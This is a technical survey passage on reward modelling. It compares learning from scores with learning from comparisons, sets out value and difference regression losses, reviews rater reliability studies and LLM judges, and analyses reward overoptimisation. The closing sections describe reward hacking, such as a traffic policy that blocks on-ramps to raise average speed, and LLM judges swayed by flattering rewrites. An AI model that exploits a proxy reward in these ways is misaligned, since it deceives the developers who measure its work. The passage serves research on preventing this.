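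Sun and colleagues also proved that a surrogate that agrees with nearly all of the judges' noisy choices must mostly agree with the true order. This guarantee is too weak to be useful at realistic levels of noise, so the case for the classifier depends on experiments. If 5% of labels are wrong at random, no surrogate can agree with more than 95% of new labels on average. At that level of agreement, the theorem guarantees the right order for at most about 11% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

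In those experiments, a gold reward model labelled pairs of responses from six language models on two datasets, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. The researchers fitted small surrogates to fixed numerical representations of the text. They then measured how much best-of-500 selection with each surrogate raised the gold reward on test prompts. Across all variations, they did more than 12,000 runs.

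With 40,000 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model did better than the classifiers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. As that share rose towards 38%, the classifiers' performance fell less, and they overtook the Bradley-Terry model. They also did better at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons when the noise was fixed at a fairly high level.

Human comparisons are often in the noisier range, as they were even for Stiennon and colleagues' trained labellers. The result is also surprising. The simulated judges made errors exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so a wrong model of the judges can't explain why Bradley-Terry did worse. The cause is probably how the surrogates learn from a limited amount of noisy data, but the experiments don't identify it.

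The choice of pairs also mattered. Two random responses to one prompt are often similar in quality, so a noisy judge frequently picks the worse one. If rewards for a prompt follow a normal distribution whose standard deviation equals the judge's noise scale, the judge labels 67.5% of random pairs correctly. If the standard deviation is twice as large, it labels 77.8% correctly.

Pairing responses to different prompts usually gives larger gaps in score, and surrogates trained on such pairs did better. To find out why, the researchers scored ten responses to each prompt with the gold model. When they paired the two middle-ranked responses, the surrogates often failed to learn anything useful. When they paired the best with the worst, comparing across prompts had a much smaller advantage. However, a gold model can easily score a poem against a piece of code, while a person may find the comparison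 meaningless.

### Fitting values or differences

The best explanation so far of when pairing helps comes from Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They assume that the feedback consists of numerical scores for several outputs per prompt, and compare two ways of fitting a surrogate to them. Value regression is ordinary squared error on each score. Value difference regression takes two outputs for the same prompt and fits the gap between their scores:

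L = average of ((s(x, yⱼ) − s(x, yₖ)) − (tⱼ − tₖ))²

where s is the surrogate reward and t is the observed score.

Lee and colleagues divide each observed score into three parts:

t = f(x, y) + b(x) + noise

The first part, f, depends on the output, and the surrogate is able to represent it. The second part, b, depends only on the prompt. Some questions are easy, for instance, and all their answers get high scores. The surrogate may be unable to represent b. Subtracting one score from another gives

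tⱼ − tₖ = f(x, yⱼ) + b(x) − f(x, yₖ) − b(x) + difference in noise = f(x, yⱼ) − f(x, yₖ) + difference in noise

so b disappears, however large or complicated it is. Like the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, b has no effect on which policy is best.

An example shows how b can distort value regression. The surrogate takes only the length of an answer as input and fits a straight line, s = w × length + c. For both prompts, each extra unit of length adds 1 to the true reward, but prompt A is easy and adds 5 to every score, while prompt B is hard and subtracts 5.

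| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 |
| A | 2 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 |

Value regression gives w = −1.35 because the long answers belong to the hard prompt, so the surrogate ranks the answers to each prompt in the wrong order. In both pairs, each extra unit of length comes with one extra point, so difference regression gives w = 1 and ranks both pairs correctly.

Differencing also makes the estimate less precise, as the same four answers show. If the two prompts are equally difficult, so that b is zero, and the scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1, both methods are right on average. Value regression compares lengths from 1 to 6, and its estimate of w has a standard error of 0.24. Difference regression uses only two gaps of one unit each, so its standard error is 1.0. Since the true value of w is 1, difference regression gets the sign wrong about 16%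 of the time if the noise is normally distributed, and value regression almost never does.

Differencing therefore removes a bias but can increase the variance. The variance is a problem when outputs for the same prompt barely differ in the features that determine quality, because their differences are then mostly noise.

For surrogates that are linear in d features, Lee and colleagues proved upper bounds on the error in predicted reward, measured after subtracting each prompt's average. Leaving out constants, logarithms and some smaller terms, the bounds are

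Value regression: ε + σ²d/N + R²α²d/N²

Difference regression: σ²d′/N + R²α′²d′/N²

Here N is the total number of scores, σ² is the variance of the noise, and R is the largest possible score. The error that remains even in the best linear fit to the full reward, including b, is ε. It doesn't shrink as N grows, and difference regression has no such term. The dimension d′ is the number of feature directions that vary among outputs for the same prompt, so it is never larger than d. The factors α and α′ measure how extreme the most unusual outputs are compared with typical ones. For difference regression, α′ becomes very large when informative differences are rare.

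One of the paper's examples has a single feature, which equals 1 for ordinary outputs and 2 for rare ones. If 1% of outputs are rare, only about 2% of pairs contain one of each, and the rest contain only noise. Value regression can estimate the feature's weight from ordinary outputs alone, because their scores also depend on that weight.

In one constructed problem with a finite list of candidate surrogates, value regression incurs a constant regret. Regret is the true reward lost by using the trained policy instead of the best one. On the same problem, difference regression finds the best policy with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows.

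These results all assume that the part of the reward the surrogate can't represent is the same for every output to a prompt. If the surrogate also can't represent something that differs between outputs, such as factual accuracy, subtraction generally won't remove the error.

Difference regression doesn't require forming pairs. If eⱼ is the prediction error for output j, the sum of (eⱼ − eₖ)² over all pairs of outputs for a prompt equals the number of outputs times the sum of (eⱼ − ē)², where ē is the average error for that prompt. A program can therefore get the same fit by subtracting each prompt's average error and applying ordinary squared error to the rest. This means the benefit comes from ignoring each prompt's average error.

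### Simulations and language-model responses

Lee and colleagues tested the trade-off in a simulation with 200 contexts, which play the role of prompts, and eight scored actions for each. The true reward depended on one feature of the action, and in most contexts the actions fell mainly on one side of that feature. With a 2% chance of seeing an action from the other side and b at zero, value regression had 0.004 lower regret than difference regression. This advantage reversed as b grew, and at the largest b tested, difference regression had 0.25 lower regret.

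In this simulation, difference regression failed badly when the chance of seeing the other side was zero, which left no informative pairs. Its regret was 0.57 to 0.84 higher than that of value regression. When at least a few informative pairs existed, value regression had only a slight advantage.

The experiment with real text used 1,000 prompts, including chat requests, mathematics and programming problems, and Reddit posts to summarise. A small language model wrote 1,000 responses to each. Three existing reward models each served in turn as the ground truth. The researchers trained linear surrogates on the language model's internal representations, using 800 of the prompts and between 2 and 512 scored responses per prompt. Each surrogate then chose one of the 1,000 responses to each of the other 200 prompts. Regret was the difference in true reward between the best available response and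 the chosen one.

With 64 or more scored responses per prompt, difference regression had significantly lower regret under all three reward models. At 512, it reduced regret by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. With fewer than 64, it had no consistent, significant advantage.

Sixty-four responses for each of 800 prompts require 51,200 scores. An automatic metric or a reward model can easily produce that many, but collecting them from people would be expensive. People scored only five summaries per article in Böhm and colleagues' data and two responses per prompt in NVIDIA's. The linear surrogates also used fixed representations. A large network that learns its own representations may be able to predict how well a prompt's responses usually score, which would leave less bias for differencing to remove.

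The theorems cover squared differences, not cross-entropy. The constant for each prompt cancels in cross-entropy too, but Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same variance trade-off holds.

One small test compared cross-entropy with value regression by using a surrogate to guide a language model's search for solutions to competition mathematics problems. With a linear surrogate, the system solved 16 of 100 problems using cross-entropy and 15 using value regression. With a small neural network, it solved 13 and 10, respectively. Each result comes from a single search run, so such small differences could easily be due to chance.

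### Which loss to use

Squared error on raw scores is better when the scores will be compared across prompts, for example to discard all outputs below a certain quality. It also suits data with few outputs per prompt, or with outputs that hardly differ, if the scores use a consistent scale and the surrogate can represent the differences between prompts.

Difference regression is likely to do better when an automatic oracle has scored dozens of outputs for every prompt and only the choice within a prompt matters. It keeps the size of the gaps between scores, which cross-entropy on converted pairs discards. Cross-entropy may be preferable when those gaps are unreliable, as can happen when a few very large rewards dominate the data.

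When developers have only comparisons and the labels are mostly right, cross-entropy is a sensible default. If the labels also record how strong each preference is, those strengths are worth using as weights. If more than about a tenth of the choices are likely to be wrong, the plain classifier is worth testing against cross-entropy. Developers who have both ratings and comparisons can fit the ratings first, then the comparisons.

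Often nobody knows in advance how large the prompt effects are. For numerical scores, Lee and colleagues tried a weighted mixture of value and difference regression and chose the weight using held-out prompts. They fitted each mixture on four-fifths of the prompts and tested how well it predicted score differences on the rest. Testing on raw scores would have favoured surrogates that had learned to predict b.

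In the simulation, this procedure performed nearly as well as the better of the two losses whenever informative pairs existed. It failed when every context contained only actions from one side of the important feature, because the held-out differences then contained no information about that feature either.

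## Do people judge more reliably by scores or by comparisons?

The usual argument for comparisons is that judges don't need a shared scale. One person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3, but both can still agree that A is better than B. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes the view that when language models are the judges, their comparisons tend to be more stable than their scores and closer to human judgement.

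The argument for scores is that they carry more information than comparisons. Two scores show roughly how far apart two outputs are, while a simple choice between the outputs gives only their order. Scoring also requires a judge to read each output only once.

In most studies, people agree somewhat more when they compare items than when they score them. The advantage is often small, and collecting more scores can sometimes make up for it at a lower cost.

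### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often measure reliability by how well judges agree with one another. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two judgements of the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two judgements picked at random from the whole dataset, which is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

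For choices, the disagreement is 0 if two answers match and 1 if they differ. Suppose two people judge ten pairs and agree on eight, and half of their 20 answers are "first" and half are "second". Dₒ is 0.2. Two of the 20 answers picked at random differ with probability 10/19, or 0.53, so alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.53 = 0.62. For scores, the disagreement is usually the squared difference, so a 5 and a 3 count four times as much as a 5 and a 4.

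Alpha measures agreement, not accuracy, so judges who all prefer longer answers can have a high alpha. Alpha also tends to be lower when the items are similar in quality, so values from different datasets are hard to compare.

### Scores and comparisons of translations

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, tested both kinds of feedback on machine translation. An earlier attempt to improve a translation system with 148,000 star ratings from e-commerce users had given disappointing results, and unreliable ratings were the suspected cause.

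The researchers took 400 German sentences from TED talks, each with two English translations from different systems. They chose translations of similar length but different quality. Sixteen students scored the 800 translations one at a time from 1 to 5. Fourteen students compared the two translations of each sentence and could also answer "no preference". A quarter of the pairs appeared twice, to test whether people judged them the same way both times.

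| Krippendorff's alpha | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, scores standardised | 0.28 | – |
| After dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| After dropping disputed translations | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Raters with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The researchers standardised each rater's scores by subtracting the rater's average and dividing by the spread. This removes differences between strict and lenient raters, and it has no equivalent for comparisons. Raters were more consistent with themselves when comparing than when scoring, but the difference was not statistically significant.

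The gap between 0.51 and 0.39 is weak evidence that people judge more reliably by scores. It is based on the eight most consistent scorers and the five most consistent comparers, whom the researchers selected with different cut-offs. When they dropped disputed translations instead of raters, comparisons were slightly more reliable.

The 2018 paper called the two formats comparable. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) said that the common belief that people judge more reliably by comparisons had proved false for machine translation, and cited the 0.51 and 0.39 as evidence. The experiment doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

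The students found comparing slightly easier than scoring. On a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very easy), they rated comparing 5.7 and scoring 4.8. Scorers struggled to weigh different types of error against each other, while comparers struggled when two translations were similar or equally bad.

### From the judgements to the trained system

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained one neural reward model on the standardised scores, using squared error, and another on the comparisons, using cross-entropy. Because 800 translations are few for a neural network, they added 90,000 translations of other kinds of text, whose rewards came from an automatic metric. About 80% of the training batches came from this extra data.

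They checked both rewards against translation error rate, which counts the edits needed to turn a translation into a reference. Fewer edits are better, so a good reward should correlate negatively with the error rate. Both correlations were weak, with a rho of −0.22 for the reward learned from scores and −0.13 for the one learned from comparisons.

Finally, they trained the translation system on each reward and evaluated it with BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. BLEU rose from 27.0 to 28.1 with the reward learned from scores and to 27.8 with the reward learned from comparisons. Training directly on the 800 scored translations, without a surrogate reward, gave 27.5.

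Kreutzer and colleagues concluded that reliable feedback leads to a better reward, which leads to a better translation system. However, they found almost the same gap between scores and comparisons when an automatic metric replaced the human judges. Simulated scores gave a rho of −0.26 and a BLEU of 28.2, while simulated comparisons gave −0.13 and 27.8. The reliability of human raters can't explain that gap, and it may not explain the gap in the main experiment either.

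Scores had two other advantages in this set-up. The 800 translations provided 800 scores to learn from but only 400 pairs. The researchers also seem to have calculated rho over translations of many sentences together, and comparing translations of one sentence doesn't determine how they rank against translations of another.

These results don't contradict the advantage that Böhm and colleagues found for cross-entropy. Böhm and colleagues changed only the loss, by turning existing scores into pairs, and had up to ten pairs per article to learn from. Kreutzer and colleagues also changed the question they asked people, and had one pair per sentence.

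### When comparing beats scoring

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh et al., 2014) analyzes the trade-off between scoring and comparing in a simple statistical model. Each of d items has a true quality. A score equals that quality plus random noise with variance σ_c². A comparison shows only which of two items seems better after noise with variance σ_o² is added to their true difference in quality.

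If judges make n judgements, spread evenly, the best achievable average squared error per item in the worst case is

Scores: dσ_c²/n

Comparisons: between 0.0008κ · dσ_o²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_o²/n

Here κ depends on how large the quality differences can be relative to the noise, and it is at most 1/4. Both errors grow with d/n, so adding items or judgements doesn't change which method is better. Comparisons are better if their noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion.

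The theorem's bounds are too loose to show how low the noise must be in practice. Even in the most favourable case, σ_c² must be more than 80 times σ_o² for the bounds to guarantee that comparing is better.

A standard large-sample calculation gives a more useful threshold when there are many items of nearly equal quality. If comparisons revealed the size of each difference, the error would be about dσ_o²/(2n), because every judgement involves two items. Revealing only the sign multiplies this by π/2. Comparing is therefore better if

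(π/4)σ_o² < σ_c², or σ_o² < 1.27σ_c²

If people compared two outputs by silently scoring each one and subtracting, the two error variances would add, giving σ_o² = 2σ_c², and scoring would be better. So comparing is worthwhile only if seeing two outputs together removes some of the error, as it might by cancelling out a rater's strictness.

Shah and colleagues found that people make fewer errors when they compare items directly than when they score them. They ran seven tasks with 100 online workers per task, randomly assigning each worker to score or to compare. They turned the scores into choices and counted the errors. When workers judged the distances between cities, 17% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 46% of choices derived from scores. The error rates were 6% and 18% for the areas of circles, and 40% and 46% for the number of spelling mistakes in a text. Comparing had the lower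 error rate in all seven tasks and took 27% to 73% as long as scoring.

The researchers also combined the judgements of five workers at a time on three tasks. Comparisons recovered the order better on all three. For city distances, Kendall's tau was 0.55 with comparisons and 0.09 with scores. For spelling mistakes it was 0.28 and 0.13, although the two methods estimated the values about equally well.

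Most of these tasks had a correct numerical answer, but there is no such answer for the quality of a text. Shah and colleagues recommend collecting a few scores and a few comparisons on items with known answers, then choosing a method based on the noise measured in each. To do this for text, developers would first have to decide whose judgement counts as the truth.

### Newer studies of people

In three recent experiments, people both scored and compared the same items. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators evaluate translations in three ways: marking the errors in one translation at a time, marking the errors in two translations side by side, or just choosing the better of two. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The researchers converted the error marks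 into choices so they could calculate alpha the same way for each method.

| Krippendorff's alpha | One at a time | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Choosing between two translations barely improved agreement. Marking errors with both translations in view improved it more, at least for English to German. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked it in the same place 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately and 68% if they saw them together. Part of the benefit of comparisons may therefore come from seeing both outputs at once, and developers could get that part by showing two outputs together and asking for a score for each. Choosing does cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations.

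Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found a clearer advantage for comparisons. Fifteen experts, five for each of three categories, judged 150 Chinese paintings. They scored five aspects of each painting from 1 to 5, then rested for two days before comparing about half of all possible pairs in their category. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among rankings on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for scores.

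Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per expert but received only one score per aspect, so W partly reflects the larger amount of comparison data. When the scores were turned into choices on the same pairs, alpha was 0.37 for comparisons and 0.31 for scores. Having seen the paintings in the first round may also have helped the experts compare them.

The comparisons took about 108 hours in total and the scores about 7. More scorers could have closed the gap in reliability at a much lower cost. If the average correlation between two raters is r, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average over k raters:

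kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.74 for comparisons and 0.62 for scores. The formula gives 0.93 for five experts who compare and 0.94 for nine who score, assuming the additional experts agree as well as the first five. Nine scorers per category would have needed about 13 hours. Zhao and colleagues combined both kinds of data. They took the order mainly from the comparisons and set the scale using paintings whose scores the experts agreed on.

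Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, reported that scores and comparisons of chatbot responses disagreed for about 59% of 500 pairs. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. Only 14% of all pairs had opposite winners. If a tie in only one format counts as half an agreement, the formats agreed 63% of the time. By the same rule, one person's comparisons agreed with the majority of three other people's 62.7% of the time. Changing the format may therefore add little to the existing disagreement between people.

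The format mattered more when the researchers tested the learned rewards. They fitted one reward to scores from GPT-3.5-Turbo and another to its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picked responses with those of a reference model, the responses picked by the comparison-trained reward won 45.1% of the time and those picked by the score-trained reward won 39.2%, against 33.9% without selection. When people scored the responses instead, the two rewards did about equally well. A test can thus favour a surrogate because its training data had the same format as the test.

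### How much better, as well as which

Comparisons can also record how strong a preference is. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected these amounts for more than 25,000 pairs, and labellers reported that each judgement took 6% to 10% longer than simply choosing between the two responses.

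They argue that choices between answers are not enough when a policy must trade off one prompt against another. Suppose policy A gives the better answer to a medical question and policy B gives the better-worded answer to a history question. One developer might care more about the medical answer and another about the wording. Both would make the same choice on each prompt, so no algorithm could tell from the choices alone which policy each developer prefers.

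The Bradley-Terry model estimates how much better one response is than another from how often it wins. But a response with a spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice might both lose nearly every time to their corrected versions, although the second mistake matters far more. Most datasets also have only one choice per pair, so they don't directly measure how often a response would win.

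In a small test, labellers judged three prompts on which two policies differed and then said which policy they preferred overall. Training on how strongly labellers said they preferred one response favoured the preferred policy in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on choices alone. The argument for using preference strength is weaker if a system trains a separate policy for each document and only has to find the best summary, because it then only needs to rank the summaries correctly.

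### Language models as judges

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues found that language-model judges are easier to mislead when they compare responses than when they score them separately. They took pairs of chatbot responses and rewrote the one the judge had liked less, making it more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts. The judge then changed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the responses directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately.

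A judge could have a low rate of changes just because it is insensitive, so the second experiment is more informative. Each prompt contained three formatting instructions that a program could check. The researchers took responses that broke at least one instruction and made them sound more assertive. This made the judges' comparisons much less accurate, especially when the response broke only one or two instructions, but hardly changed the accuracy of their scores.

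When two responses followed all the instructions equally well and differed only in style, language model judges gave them the same score 85% to 93% of the time. When asked to compare them, the judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time. The judges were open models from 2024 with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and newer models may be harder to mislead.

Landesberg found the opposite weakness in scores from GPT-5, a newer model. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels favoured one. When asked to compare the responses directly, it almost always chose one, and 78.5% of its choices were correct. So scores can miss real differences in quality, while comparisons can produce a preference where no relevant difference exists.

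Comparing also takes much more work as the number of candidates grows. When Landesberg took the number of tokens into account in a best-of-four test, comparing all the pairs did worse than scoring for both GPT-5 and a smaller judge.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that a judge's consistency is a poor guide to how well it recovers a human ranking. The pairs that contribute most to measured inconsistency are often close in quality and tend to matter least for the ranking. Random errors on these pairs largely cancel out. But a judge that always prefers the more assertive response will look consistent, and a surrogate fitted to its choices will learn to reward assertiveness.

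## Does a high ranking correlation guarantee a good policy?

A high ranking correlation does not guarantee a good policy. The guarantee that rankings do provide depends on the largest error among all possible outputs, whereas Spearman's rho averages errors over a sample. Training also pushes the policy towards the outputs the surrogate rates highest, which may be rare in the sample. Even a surrogate that ranks every output correctly can train a policy very slowly.

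### The bound behind RELIS

Gao and colleagues proved a limit on how much a policy trained on a learned ranking can lose. As in their summarisation system, the reward is an output's rank, from 1 for the worst of N possible outputs to N for the best. Write σ*(y) for an output's true rank and σ̂(y) for its rank under the surrogate. The proof makes two assumptions:

- The surrogate misplaces no output by more than ε ranks, so |σ̂(y) − σ*(y)| ≤ ε for every y.
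- The learning algorithm finds a policy whose average surrogate rank is within δ of the highest possible.

The proof then takes three steps:

1. The best policy for the surrogate always produces the surrogate's top output, which has a surrogate rank of N. The trained policy's average surrogate rank is therefore at least N − δ.
2. No output's true rank is more than ε below its surrogate rank. The same holds for averages, so the trained policy's average true rank is at least N − δ − ε.
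3. No policy can have an average true rank above N, so the trained policy loses at most ε + δ ranks.

With 3,000 outputs, an ε of 50 and a δ of 10, the policy's average true rank is at least 2,940.

However, ε has to cover every possible output, and a fit to random summaries can't establish that. Gao and colleagues cite a sorting algorithm by Maystre and Grossglauser (2017) that meets this condition given enough comparisons, but it can only rank the outputs it compares. The bound is also in ranks, and the theorem doesn't convert a loss of ranks into a loss of ROUGE.

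The second step assumes more than it needs. The policy's exact loss is

N − average σ*(y) = (N − average σ̂(y)) + average (σ̂(y) − σ*(y))

where all the averages are over the trained policy's own outputs. The first term is at most δ. The second is the amount by which the surrogate overrates what the policy actually produces. A surrogate can badly misplace outputs that the policy never produces without doing any harm.

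### An average can hide the worst error

Suppose a surrogate ranks 3,000 outputs, moving the worst one to the top and leaving the rest in order. The worst output moves 2,999 places and each of the others moves one, so the squared differences add up to 2,999² + 2,999 = 2,999 × 3,000. Then

ρ = 1 − (6 × 2,999 × 3,000) / (3,000 × 2,999 × 3,001) = 1 − 6/3,001 = 0.998

This surrogate has a ranking accuracy of 99.93%, but the policy that maximises the surrogate always produces the worst output. Here ε is 2,999, so the bound guarantees only an average rank of at least 1.

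NDCG on the top 30 falls to about 0.89 if the gain is the rank value. This is a larger drop than rho's, but 0.89 still looks good compared with the average of 0.50 for a random order, and it is higher than any score the RELIS reward achieved. NDCG@1 would be close to zero and would reveal the problem, provided the test sample includes the bad output.

Requiring a higher rho can't fix this either. For rho alone to rule out an error of 30 ranks among 3,000 outputs, it would have to exceed 0.9999998.

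In practice, researchers calculate rho on a small sample. If a surrogate badly overrates one output in every 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 has a 97% chance of containing no overrated outputs. But 20 billion candidate summaries would include 200,000 overrated ones for a policy to find.

A surrogate whose reward values have low error can also produce a bad policy. Fluri and colleagues state in the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that low training error does not guarantee low regret. For example, suppose true rewards run from 0 to just under 1, and an output with a true reward of 0 appears in the test data with probability p. If a surrogate gives that output a score of 1 and every other output its true reward, its average error is only p, but the policy that maximises the surrogate always chooses that output and gets a true reward of 0.

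A low enough average error on a given test distribution rules out a large error on any one output. If every output has a probability of at least p and the average error is e, no output can have an error above e/p. But a language model can write so many different texts that p is tiny, and no achievable e is small enough for this bound to be useful.

### Training gives the highest scores the most weight

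In the example with 3,000 outputs, mild selection does little harm. Suppose a program draws n different outputs at random and keeps the one the surrogate ranks highest. It returns the bad output only if that output is among the n.

| Outputs drawn | Average true rank of the one kept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,501 |
| 10 | 2,719 |
| 54 | 2,893 |
| 300 | 2,692 |
| 1,000 | 1,999 |
| 3,000 | 1 |

As developers optimise a policy harder against the surrogate, the policy's true quality rises and then collapses, although the surrogate and its rho don't change. Whether a surrogate is good enough therefore depends on how hard the developers optimise against it.

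Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. Developers usually subtract a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the trained policy π has moved from the starting policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

If λ is the weight of the penalty, the ideal result of training is a policy that reweights the starting policy's outputs:

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(s(x, y)/λ)

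where s is the surrogate reward. If one output scores 0.1 more than another, training multiplies its relative probability by 2.7 when λ is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.01. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats judging a reward by its policy as a prediction problem with exponential weights. Rho gives all the outputs equal weight.

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated what this means for errors in different parts of the ranking. They measured true reward as a percentile among the starting policy's outputs. They also assumed the surrogate's score depends only on the true reward and has the same distribution. Under these assumptions, the KL divergence depends only on λ, so surrogates can be compared at the same distance from the starting policy.

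A surrogate that reverses the top 10% of outputs and ranks the rest correctly has a rho of 0.998. One that ranks the top 10% correctly and reverses the rest has a rho of −0.46. At λ = 0.01, which moves the policy about as far as best-of-100 selection, the formula in *Chasing the Tail* gives an average percentile of 91 for the first surrogate and 99 for the second. A perfect surrogate also reaches 99. So a high rho isn't necessary for a good policy, as long as the top of the ranking is right.

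A real surrogate's scores may depend on an answer's length or tone, so two equally good answers can get very different scores. The theorem assumes this doesn't happen.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea with rubrics, which a language model refined by looking for differences between pairs of responses. On medical questions, the policy trained on the initial rubrics beat a reference model 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics raised this to 22.4% with one pair from a weaker model, 26.5% with one pair from a stronger model, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of strong responses. This fits the claim that telling excellent responses apart matters most, though GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and picked the winners.

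### How overoptimisation looks in experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured how the true reward rose and then fell. They optimised each surrogate with best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning and tracked the gold model's score, or gold reward, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold reward followed two simple curves:

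Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the surrogate's errors reduce that gain. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then confirmed its predictions with up to 60,000.

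Larger surrogates had a smaller β, so policies could move further before the gold reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but surrogates of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

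The paper also considers a case in which a correlation would guarantee improvement. Suppose the surrogate equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If the correlation between the surrogate and the true reward is 0.6, every gain of one standard deviation in surrogate reward brings an average gain of 0.6 standard deviations in true reward, however far selection goes, so the true reward would never fall. Since the gold reward did fall, the surrogates' errors can't all have been of this kind. The researchers thought the main cause was patterns that stop holding outside the training data. For example, if longer answers are better in the training data, a surrogate may keep scoring longer answers higher well after the extra length has stopped helping.

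These experiments left open how far a policy should move for a given amount of data. In 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived a limit for a simplified case. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence allowed, σ the standard deviation of true reward, and p the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Then

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The second part of the limit depends on the number of relevant responses in the comparisons. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of n draws from a normal distribution is about σ√(2 log n) above the average. Once K reaches roughly log(pM), increasing it further can't raise this limit but gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

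The theorem assumes that every response has an independent, normally distributed reward. Under this assumption, a comparison gives no information about responses outside the dataset, but real reward models generalise to new responses.

To test the formula, the researchers increased M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that selection could reach. For the smallest surrogate with error-free labels, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The gain was clearly slow and roughly logarithmic, but for this surrogate the fits are too close to choose between √log M and log M. Multiplying the amount of data by 500 raises √log M by only 40%.

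Aouad and colleagues selected from or reweighted a fixed set of 8,192 responses per prompt instead of training a policy. Their results therefore don't cover any strange outputs that a trained policy would produce but the starting policy almost never would.

### A correlation that breaks down

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this breakdown. The surrogate must first correlate positively with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the policy before training. This is a Pearson correlation, not a rank correlation. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the surrogate earns less true reward than the base policy.

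One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. The true goal is short commutes, and the surrogate is average speed. When cars behave like human drivers, higher average speeds are associated with shorter commutes. But the policy trained on speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, but the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

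The main theorem shows how much a correlation does guarantee. For a policy that produces one output per prompt, let c be the correlation under the base policy π₀. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c) × (surrogate gain − √((1 − c²) χ²))

where each gain is in standard deviations under π₀, and

χ² = Σ π(y | x)² / π₀(y | x) − 1

is another measure of how far the policy has moved.

The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy. The surrogate can then be split into two parts:

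s = c × r + √(1 − c²) × z

where r is the true reward and z is an error uncorrelated with r under the base policy. Under the new policy, the average of z can rise to at most √χ², by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. In the worst case, all of this rise inflates the surrogate reward. Subtracting it and dividing by c gives the bound.

For best-of-n selection, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the surrogate's scores are normally distributed and c is 0.6, close to the rank correlations that RELIS achieved, the theorem guarantees an improvement only up to best-of-7. If c is 0.9, it guarantees one up to about best-of-55. Selection may still help at larger n, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

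The theorem assumes the new policy produces only outputs the base policy could have produced. It also assumes c is known, but developers have to estimate it from judged outputs.

### What staying close to the starting policy repairs

The theorem supports the common practice of penalising a policy for moving away from its starting point, but it suggests using χ² instead of KL. The difference is largest for outputs that were very rare under the starting policy. If a policy raises the probability of one nonsensical answer from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only 0.08, while χ² is about 100.

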